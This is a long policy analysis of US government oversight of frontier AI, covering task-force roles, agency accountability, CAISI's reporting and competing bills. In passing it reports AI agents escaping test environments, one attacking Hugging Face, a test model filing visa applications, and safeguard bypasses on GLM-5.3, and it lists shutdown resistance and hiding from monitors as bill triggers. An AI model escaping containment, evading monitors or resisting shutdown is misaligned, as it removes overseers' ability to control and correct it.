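|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the task force; runs the Accord working group with Cairncross |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
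| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Michael's job may be the most important of these after a disaster, because the first official to hear about an incident has a head start in deciding how to respond. The White House asked him to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That week the leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model prompted this by submitting visa applications. But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so the warning had no penalty attached.

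Officials had good reason to want faster reports from companies. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) that OpenAI and other firms then disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

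At the November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The members also discussed how to persuade banks, power companies and other essential services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force needs Congress for this, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about digital threats, was due to expire in December. If it lapses, Michael could still ask companies for reports, but their lawyers would have a new reason to advise against sharing them.

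Clayton said the government would rely on the FTC or the Justice Department for punishment. At the FTC, Ferguson had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing group METR over agents that escaped their test environments. He was also present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord, and his own task force is asking for cooperation from these two companies he is investigating. The Justice Department had set up a group in early November to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that the group would also be the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

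It is unclear what will happen after the task force's term ends on February 12. Kupor told Curi that the task force might divide AI regulation among several federal agencies, though he thought it was too early to know. He also opposed fixed rules, arguing that they could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. A split would match how the members already divide the work, and it would leave no single agency in charge of responding to a disaster. If a disaster struck before the term ended, Trump could extend the task force, since he created it, but its members would still have to rely on agencies for all legal authority.

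### Which agencies gained and which lost

| Agency | Gained in 2026 | Lost or missed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (BIS) | Showed that it can halt a model | No role in the June order; no task force leader | Strong gain in practice |
| Commerce (CAISSI) | Reviews of leading models, if it runs them | Only consulted in June; plan to move three senior staff to the White House | Mixed |
| NSA | Decides which models are covered; sets tests for national security AI | No task force leader | Gain on paper |
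| Defense | Incident reporting, through Michael; power over AI suppliers | Little | Gain |
| Director of national intelligence | Leadership of the task force | Little | Largest rise, but temporary |
| FTC | Enforcement role; investigation of two leading developers | Little | Gain |
| Justice | Enforcement role; new AI group | Little | Modest gain |
| Treasury | Clearinghouse; joint lead on the review framework | No task force leader | Gain in June, then decline |
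| Energy | National security work under the Genesis Mission | No role in reviewing commercial models | Little change |
| Homeland Security (CISA) | Joint lead on the review framework | Incident reporting and critical infrastructure went to others | Loss |

These gains would not all last. BIS, the FTC and the Justice Department act under statutes, so they would keep their powers even if Trump dissolved the task force. The NSA keeps its say over covered frontier models until a president revokes the June order. Clayton's and Michael's new roles expire in February unless Trump renews them.

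The Treasury's position is less clear. In June and again in October, Curi counted Bessent among the officials shaping policy behind the scenes, but the Treasury has no visible role in the work on incidents. If Bessent left, the Treasury would probably keep the clearinghouse and little else.

Homeland Security fared worst in the division of AI oversight. In June Trump made it one of three departments responsible for the review framework, and its agency CISA ordinarily protects critical infrastructure. But by November a Pentagon official was drafting the rules for reporting AI incidents, and the head of the personnel office was running the committee on critical infrastructure.

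## To whom each agency answers

The President can fire the head of every agency that might take control of frontier AI. Since the Supreme Court's Slaughter ruling, that includes the FTC's commissioners. The agencies differ much more in which members of Congress oversee them, which auditors can read their files, what they must publish and who can sue them. Those differences would determine whether anyone outside the executive branch learned that an official had blocked a model for a bad reason or allowed a dangerous one.

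### The rules on paper

| Candidate | Who picks the head | Main committees | Inspectors and auditors | What the public can get | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | President, with Senate vote; Commerce picks CAISSI's director | CAISSI: House Science, Senate Commerce. BIS: House Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking | Commerce inspector general; GAO | Records on request, except company secrets and export license files | Companies and customers, on narrow grounds for export orders |
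| Energy | President, with Senate vote | House Energy and Commerce, House Science, Senate Energy; Armed Services for weapons work | Energy inspector general; GAO | Records on request, except nuclear secrets | Companies, on ordinary grounds |
| Homeland Security | President, with Senate vote | The two homeland security committees, and many others | Inspector general, whom the secretary can stop in some cases; GAO | Records on request, except much of what companies share about infrastructure | Companies, though orders to agencies are hard to challenge |
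| NSA | President, with Senate vote | Intelligence and Armed Services | NSA and Defense inspectors general; GAO, with limits | Almost nothing | Companies that know of a decision; much evidence secret |
| Defense | President, with Senate vote | Armed Services | Inspector general, whom the secretary can stop in some cases; GAO | Records on request, except classified ones | Suppliers, as Anthropic did |
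| White House task force | President alone | None of its own | No inspector general; GAO has little leverage | Whatever the White House releases | Nobody directly; only the agency that carries out a decision |

The Senate does not vote on CAISSI's director. That post is vacant, but the Senate did confirm the acting head, Arvind Raman, for his other job running NIST, according to MeriTalk. The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force needed Senate votes for their regular jobs, but not for this one. Trump did not describe any oversight of the force when he announced it, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The intelligence committees, which oversee his regular job, hold most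 of their meetings behind closed doors.

Moving AI testing to the NSA would not protect testers from politics. Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, a year before the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI.

Commerce's two AI offices answer to different House committees. The Science Committee oversees the office that tests AI models, and the Foreign Affairs Committee oversees BIS, so in June 2026 no House committee oversaw both the tests of Anthropic's models and the order that halted them. Homeland Security's leaders have answered to many more committees. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that they appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees.

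Each department has an inspector general, a watchdog who can demand its records. The defense and homeland security secretaries can stop an inquiry that touches on matters such as intelligence, but Congress must then be told. The commerce secretary has no such power. The President can remove any inspector general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including those at Defense and Energy. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving advance notice, but did not reinstate them.

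GAO can audit almost any agency, but it cannot sue for foreign intelligence files, and it has done badly in disputes with the White House. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its records. The agency can withhold classified material and trade secrets, which would cover much of any AI test. A law on cooperative research also lets laboratories like NIST withhold commercially sensitive results from some joint projects for up to five years. The NSA has a broader exemption under a 1959 law, and doesn't have to disclose anything about its activities or even how many people it employs. In 1993, an appeals court ruled that a White House deregulation task force that George H. W. Bush had led as vice president was not an agency, so it didn't have to release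 its records.

The FTC is the most open of the agencies that could act against an AI company. It normally publishes its complaints and takes public comments on proposed settlements, and a company can fight the case in court. An FTC case would therefore leave the best public record, but it would also be one of the slowest.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Trump's June 2 order, and CAISI would keep testing models internally. Officials worried that models like Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some of their colleagues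 thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. He works in the White House and has no legal authority over NIST, so White House officials were already directing the center months before reporters learned of a new reporting line.

The center has continued to publish some research, although an Associated Press story in November said it had stopped. NIST lists several releases since June, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. None of the assessments listed since June is of an American model, most likely because officials exempted Chinese models from the pause.

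Those reports include American models but don't name them. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), American and British testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 real software flaws, those American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show how well those safeguards work.

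The public lost less than the headlines implied, because the center had published little about American models before June. Most of its recent assessments were of Chinese models, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the center's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. But people most wanted an independent account in June, because Commerce was about to halt two models whose safeguards the center had examined.

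Companies have filled part of the gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. That may well be right, but Anthropic benefits from the comparison, and the government has published nothing that would let a reader check the results for Anthropic's models.

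Two members of Congress wrote letters about CAISI to different recipients. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26 and copied Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" but did not ask why the reports had stopped. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the center to work with it.

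Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. His letter demanded the specific justification for removing two directors, taking down documents about testing agreements and blocking the reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Most of it concerned China, because the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which Trump's AI Action Plan had assigned it to study. Khanna wanted answers by September 1. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

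Neither letter had legal force. A committee can compel testimony by subpoena, but its majority normally controls that power, and Khanna was in the minority. The officials also had no legal duty to publish, because no statute sets out what the center must do. If Congress required the center to publish a summary of each evaluation, officials could not stop the summaries without breaking the law or persuading Congress to change it.

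### The informal line to the White House

In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on November 8, two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story quoted no current staff. Their account fits the October plan to move three senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters, the three were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross because of coordination problems with Commerce.

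Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or soften findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these policies. The story includes no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting one in an unpublished assessment.

The story calls CAISSI an independent division of Commerce, but the commerce secretary could always overrule its staff. The new arrangement mainly makes it harder to tell who is responsible. On paper, the center's staff answer to Raman, who answers to Lutnick, the commerce secretary. If a White House aide phoned a tester and asked them to leave something out, there might be no document for an inspector to find, and Lutnick could truthfully tell a committee that he had given no such instruction.

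Supporters argue that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, since the center seems to have had little say over the June halt. The money is less certain, because Congress funds the center through Commerce.

Oversight also depends on which White House office the staff report to. Congress created the offices that Kratsios and Cairncross run, and the Senate confirmed both men. Kratsios testified about the center in July, and the Freedom of Information Act covers his office. The staff would be much easier to oversee under him than under the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, whose job needs no Senate vote.

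### What the June order keeps secret

Two weeks after Trump signed the order, Hickok (2026) objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that it requires no unclassified report to Congress, gives GAO no role and leaves no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Hickok, president of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, contrasted this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish their criteria and courts and journalists can eventually see the records.

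The text the White House published largely supports this. The process for measuring hacking ability is classified, and nothing in the order requires a report to the public or to Congress. The order does not mention GAO or freedom of information requests, but the laws governing them still apply, since a president cannot repeal a statute by order and Trump told agencies to carry out this order consistently with existing law. In practice this makes little difference, because a requester would still face the exemption for classified material and, at the NSA, the 1959 law as well.

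The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments are to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Budd thought the NSA director would decide when sharing was appropriate, but Trump let the director decide only which models qualify. Hickok also worried that an intelligence agency would help choose the organizations that get early access. The order leaves that choice to developers and "the Federal Government", without naming an agency.

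A company could not sue officials under the order for misapplying it, because Trump included the usual clause denying anyone enforceable rights. It would have to sue over a violation of some other law.

Hickok accepts the best argument for secrecy, that adversaries could learn from a published test which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy may also make companies more willing to share unreleased models, since a developer that hands one over risks leaked trade secrets or embarrassing results in the press. But OpenAI asked policymakers to strengthen CAISI while the center was still publishing reports, so publication evidently hadn't put off at least one major developer.

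The argument about attackers is also hard to reconcile with the Kimi K3 report that NIST published in July. In it, NIST disclosed that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, which is useful information for a criminal choosing a model. Officials could reply that defenders needed the warning because the Chinese company was about to release the model for anyone to download, whereas an American company can fix a flaw in private first. That is a good reason to delay a report until the company has fixed the flaw, but not to withhold it permanently.

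### One halt under three arrangements

Lutnick's June 12 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows why the choice of agency would matter. Commerce's letter was unclassified, so Anthropic could tell the public about it that night, which led to the protests, the customer's lawsuit and the questions from Congress. But hardly anyone saw the reasons for the order, because the center's tests stayed unpublished.

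If Congress had instead given the power to the NSA director, the director could have relied on classified tests to order Anthropic to hold back the same models before release. Customers would not have noticed anything missing, so none would have sued, and security experts would not have protested. Even at Anthropic, most engineers might have lacked the clearance to read the findings they needed to fix the problem.

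A few members of Congress might have learned more. Federal law requires spy agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, and no comparable law makes Commerce tell Congress about model tests. The committees could therefore have seen the evaluation, though they could not have discussed it in public. However, the NSA's lawyers might have argued that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity.

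Anthropic would have had a stronger legal claim against the NSA than against an export order, but it would have been harder to prove in court. The exemption that shields export orders from most lawsuits over arbitrary decisions would not cover the NSA unless Congress extended it. A 2014 ruling would also help Anthropic. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had challenged a presidential order to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and the appeals court in Washington held that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. But in Anthropic's case the important evidence would be classified. A judge could read it without Anthropic's lawyers present and would probably defer to the agency, as the same court did in September when it upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

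The testers' whistleblower protections would change too. A Commerce employee who believed a manager had hidden a dangerous result could generally take unclassified evidence to a journalist or any member of Congress, with some legal protection against retaliation. The law that provides this protection does not cover NSA employees, who have to use channels such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

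An intelligence agency would bring advantages in return. Its staff could compare a model's methods with the government's own secret hacking tools. Companies might report a safeguard bypass sooner if they expected it to stay private, and the developer could then repair the flaw before criminals heard of it. In June, by contrast, the existence of a bypass became public within about a day. These advantages are greatest when the danger is an outside attacker. If a model harmed people by accident, or a chatbot encouraged children to hurt themselves, there would be no adversary to hide information from, and secrecy would mostly protect the company and the officials who had approved the model.

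Under a White House task force, the June decision would have looked much the same to the public, because someone like Lutnick would still have had to sign the letter. Customers could have sued Commerce. But the records showing why officials acted would have been in the White House, which has no inspector general, and a request for them would have had little chance of success. The actual decision came close to this, since Trump reportedly authorized the halt himself. The House could question Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about an order his department had issued. It would have had much more trouble questioning Wiles, because presidents of both parties have claimed that Congress cannot force their closest advisers to testify.

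## Which agency Congress and outside experts would choose

In March 2001, six months before the September 11 attacks, Representative Mac Thornberry of Texas introduced a bill to combine FEMA, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard into a homeland security agency. Congress did not pass it, but put all four in the department it created in 2002, along with many other agencies that Thornberry had not proposed to move. After a disaster, legislators often start from an existing proposal and change it a great deal.

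Congress and outside experts would now start from the AI bills of 2025 and 2026. Most of these bills would keep oversight of frontier AI in the Commerce Department, and none has become law.

### Commerce: a statute for the testing center

Two bipartisan bills would establish Commerce's testing center in law without letting it order companies to do anything. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate bill in February 2026 with another Republican and two Democrats. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would keep the center inside NIST, where it would assess AI systems using only public information or what companies volunteer. One of its many duties would be to consult CISA and write a toolkit for recovering from cyber incidents that involve AI.

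The House bill has gone further. Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 18, six days after the Anthropic shutdown, and the Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the center's 2026 appropriation but less than the $27 million Trump requested for 2027. A House rule kept the sum at that level, Transformer reported, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the amount.

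The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives the director no power to make or enforce rules, and companies could still refuse testing. The director could choose whether to publish results, so officials could repeat the June pause on reports without breaking the law. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's.

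The bill would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and it would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. No one from CAISI was among the officials who first discussed Fable 5.

However, no government could use information that a company gives the center to regulate that company's related activities, presumably so that companies feel comfortable sharing it. If a court decided that this information includes test results, BIS could not use them to justify halting a model, which is roughly how Kessler defended the June order. After a disaster, the one office able to act might therefore be barred from using the government's best evidence.

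The bill would also let the secretary study moving the center elsewhere in Commerce or making it a separate agency within the department. Some members have considered moving it out of Commerce, including to the State Department or the Pentagon, according to Transformer.

### Commerce: licensed auditors and a power to halt

In early June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have moved the center out of NIST, authorized $100 million a year for three years and put the director in charge of licensing private auditors. Large developers would have had to hire one of them, and all frontier developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the director, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation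 bill* put the penalty at $1 million per violation. Companies would not have had to follow their auditors' recommendations.

The draft failed for reasons other than its choice of Commerce. Most Democrats would not accept its three-year ban on many state AI laws, and industry disliked the audits. A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

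Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. One of its cosponsors, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that very week, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The bill keeps the licensed auditors for the largest developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It also adds a power to halt a model, which would work like this:

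1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that it will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
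3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

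A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unlike export law, this power would cover a model that a company was still training or using only internally with American staff.

The company and Congress would learn more than they did in the June shutdown. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days and, at the hearing, show the company all the information behind it. But a halt as short as June's would end before any court could judge whether the secretary had good grounds for it.

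The sponsors also tried to stop presidents from going around the process by making it the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give Commerce sole authority over such restrictions, but it would leave a large gap. Lutnick justified the June letter by the risk that foreign military spies would use Anthropic's models. A future secretary who gave the same reason could argue that the bill did not apply and keep using export law.

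The weakest part of the bill is the office that would run the system. The bill does not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the new under secretary for AI security, with no money and no special hiring authority. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and auditors. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation required for the department's other under secretaries. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before ordering a halt but could ignore the advice. The post also reports that CAISI had just lost its director and Paul Christiano, its best-known researcher.

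Supporters see the light structure as a strength. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for licensing auditors instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, similarly argued that competing auditors can improve their methods and that the government can revoke a license if an auditor's work proves poor. Using private auditors could relieve the shortage of federal evaluators, but it would move the shortage to the private sector, where auditors would compete with AI companies for the same people. Commerce would also still need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

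The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce address the staffing problem differently, by sponsoring a federally funded research center, a laboratory that works for an agency over the long term but whose staff are not civil servants. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs, is one example. Such a laboratory could pay more than Commerce can, which matters because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the normal federal pay cap and senior researchers at least five times as much.

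A prototype with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored center with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. One of the laboratory's jobs would be to decide which models might warrant export controls, so it would connect the testing and licensing work that Commerce kept apart in June. But recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up, so if Commerce announced the laboratory the week after a disaster in January 2027, it would probably open in mid-2028.

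### The case for and against Commerce

In April 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, listed four options for overseeing the most dangerous models: Commerce, Energy, a new agency or a council of agencies. They chose Commerce, and their bill that December would have created an AI Safety Review Office there to review the largest models for biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking risks before release. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired. The Commerce bills of 2026 don't revive this review. They provide for tests and audits, and in one case a halt, but no standing requirement to get approval for each release.

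The best argument for Commerce is that it already has testing agreements, evaluators and an office that has halted a model. Any other department would have to acquire these in the months after a disaster.

Critics reply that Commerce would go easy on the AI industry because the department exists to promote economic growth. The June shutdown counts against this view, and research on agencies with conflicting goals only partly supports it. The objection would be much stronger after a disaster involving a model that Commerce had tested and allowed to stay on the market. Congress would then be deciding whether to give more power to officials who had just failed, and the secretary's reasons for not acting might be in an unpublished report.

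### Homeland Security: a kill switch

The day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed giving much the same power to a different department. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing. The bill would require these companies to be able to throttle a system, shut it down or cut off particular users, and to report incidents within 15 days.

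The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could do so only after a system had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage that nobody intended, resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitors or escaped its operators' control. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, would get an answer within five days and could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. It could get before a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

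These triggers would not have covered the June episode, because the bill does not count a way around Fable 5's safeguards as an incident. They might not have covered the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face either, because the bill excludes what happens during structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that the agent was still in a test, although it had broken out. A court might well reject that argument, but the dispute would come during the emergency.

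The case for Homeland Security is strongest when a faulty model is running inside hospitals or power grids, because switching it off could do further harm. CISA knows the operators of these systems, and the bill directs the secretary to weigh the risk of disrupting the systems and to consider moving them to a backup or an older model. But CISA has lost about a thousand employees, and the bill provides no money to hire more. Establishing that a model had concealed its intentions would take a skilled AI evaluator, and CISA would probably have to borrow one from Commerce.

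The two bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would bar any other law from authorizing a halt over imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's procedure, and the kill switch bill does not. Congress would have to choose between the two departments or write rules for dividing the power.

### Energy: mandatory testing

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose the Energy Department in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department would have 90 days to start a testing program for the most advanced systems, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, model weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence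 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. No other current bill would make government testing compulsory. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization, the strongest form of control.

The proposal includes no funding. *Review* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, noted that the department would not formally regulate anyone but called the combination of mandatory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" and said it was certain to grow. The department would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress each year.

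Supporters of the Department of Energy point to its secure laboratories. In 2024 Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, then chairman of the Senate energy committee, proposed a *Department of Energy AI Act* that cited the department's 17 laboratories, more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and classified computers. He wanted $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to the bill's entry in the AGORA database, which now lists it as defunct. The department's experience with classified work would make it a natural place to test whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon.

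But Energy has no record of regulating commercial software. Hawley and Blumenthal also want the program to track risks to civil liberties and workers, according to Hawley's office, and nuclear laboratories have little expertise in either. The move also would not resolve the conflict of interest that worries critics of Commerce, because Energy is building AI itself through the Genesis Mission. Congress broke up the department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, over a similar conflict.

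The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has not moved since September 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department's AI work but not the Energy Department, so the committee's members would give up influence by passing it.

### A new department or agency

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The new department would have no industry to promote and no older mission competing for its attention. If existing agencies passed responsibility to one another during a disaster, supporters could cite that failure as a reason to create the department.

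Rasser makes a more moderate case for a new body. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, adequate resources and safeguards against industry influence. He also wants the agency and allied governments to accept each other's findings. The usual objection is that AI companies or the White House would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the June shutdown already looked like capture, since officials acted on one company's claim about another company's product without a trusted process to check it.

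He is right that having no agency does not keep politics out. But he wants the new agency to be better insulated from politics than the present arrangement, and since the Slaughter ruling Congress cannot protect the agency's leaders from dismissal. Published criteria and a right to a hearing would be more realistic protections, and Congress could also apply them to an existing agency, as the FRONTIER Act partly does.

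A new department would also take a long time to set up. Congress took 440 days after September 11 to create the Department of Homeland Security, which could draw its staff from existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to take the testing center from Commerce and hackers from the NSA, over the objections of both, or hire hundreds of people whom AI companies also want. Even if the law creating it were signed within weeks of a disaster, the department would probably rely on testers who still worked elsewhere for its first year.

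### Letting the industry police itself

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy think tank, has suggested leaving much of the work to the companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) summarizes a plan by CFR researcher Vinh Nguyen under which Jay Clayton, as head of the Super Intelligence Force, could let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers, is a well-known example on Wall Street.

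An industry-run body could start work in weeks and use the companies' own experts, which no department could match. But the institute the nuclear industry founded after Three Mile Island worked alongside a commission that could shut down reactors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule Wall Street's self-regulator. An AI body would have no comparable regulator behind it, so a company that disliked a finding could leave. It would also be hard to defend politically if one of its founders had built the model that caused the disaster.

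### What Congress could pass in a hurry

| Proposal | Home | Control | Money and staff | Main safeguards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Commerce, inside NIST | Voluntary testing and standards | Wider power to hire experts | Uses only public or volunteered information | In Senate committee since February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Commerce, inside NIST | Voluntary testing and standards | $20 million a year; 15 specially paid experts | Yearly report to Congress; ends after five years | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
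| Great American AI Act | Commerce, outside NIST | Required audits | $100 million a year for three years | Licensed auditors; powers end after three years | Draft only |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce, under a new under secretary | Required audits; halt | None specified for the new office | Hearing, time limits, court review, notice to Congress | Introduced July 2026; in House committees |
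| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security, through CISA | Halt | None | Quick appeal, court review, report to Congress | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy | Compulsory testing before release | None | Yearly recommendations to Congress | In Senate committee since September 2025 |

All of these bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them the same week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, had pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

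Interest is growing in both parties. In November, 26 House members, still a small share of the chamber, founded a caucus on AI safety, with Moran as one of its three leaders. Seven of the 26 were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

Any compromise would most likely pass as part of the annual defense bill, because Congress passes one every year. Congress passed the main federal law on AI research, which the AI Security and Innovation Act would amend, as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2021. In early December 2026, members were considering stricter controls on AI chip exports for this year's bill, according to The Washington Sun. Those controls would give BIS more work.

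The number of bills that favor Commerce somewhat overstates its lead. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, so members who write AI bills there tend to build on NIST. After a disaster, party leaders and the White House would take over the drafting, as they did in 2002, and would care less about committee boundaries.

Even so, Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act's halt power faster than the rest of the bill. Legislators could vote on that section alone, because it names an existing official and needs no new office to begin. The auditing system would take at least six months of rulemaking before anyone could license an auditor, and it would need funding that the bill does not yet provide. If Congress rushed the bill, it would be most likely to cut or weaken the time limits, the hearing and the restriction on the President, since the White House would have the least reason to want them.

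## Which agency would lead after each kind of AI shock

Congress would need weeks at least to pass any of these bills. In the first days after a disaster, officials would follow existing emergency plans for cyberattacks, epidemics and nuclear accidents. These plans assign a lead agency by type of incident, so different agencies could lead the response to the same AI model, depending on the harm it did.

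### The emergency plans

The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41, divides the lead after a serious hacking incident among three agencies. The FBI investigates and tries to stop the attackers. Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims repair their systems and works out who else is at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence combines what the intelligence agencies know. The department responsible for the victims' industry joins them, such as the Treasury for banks or Energy for the power grid.

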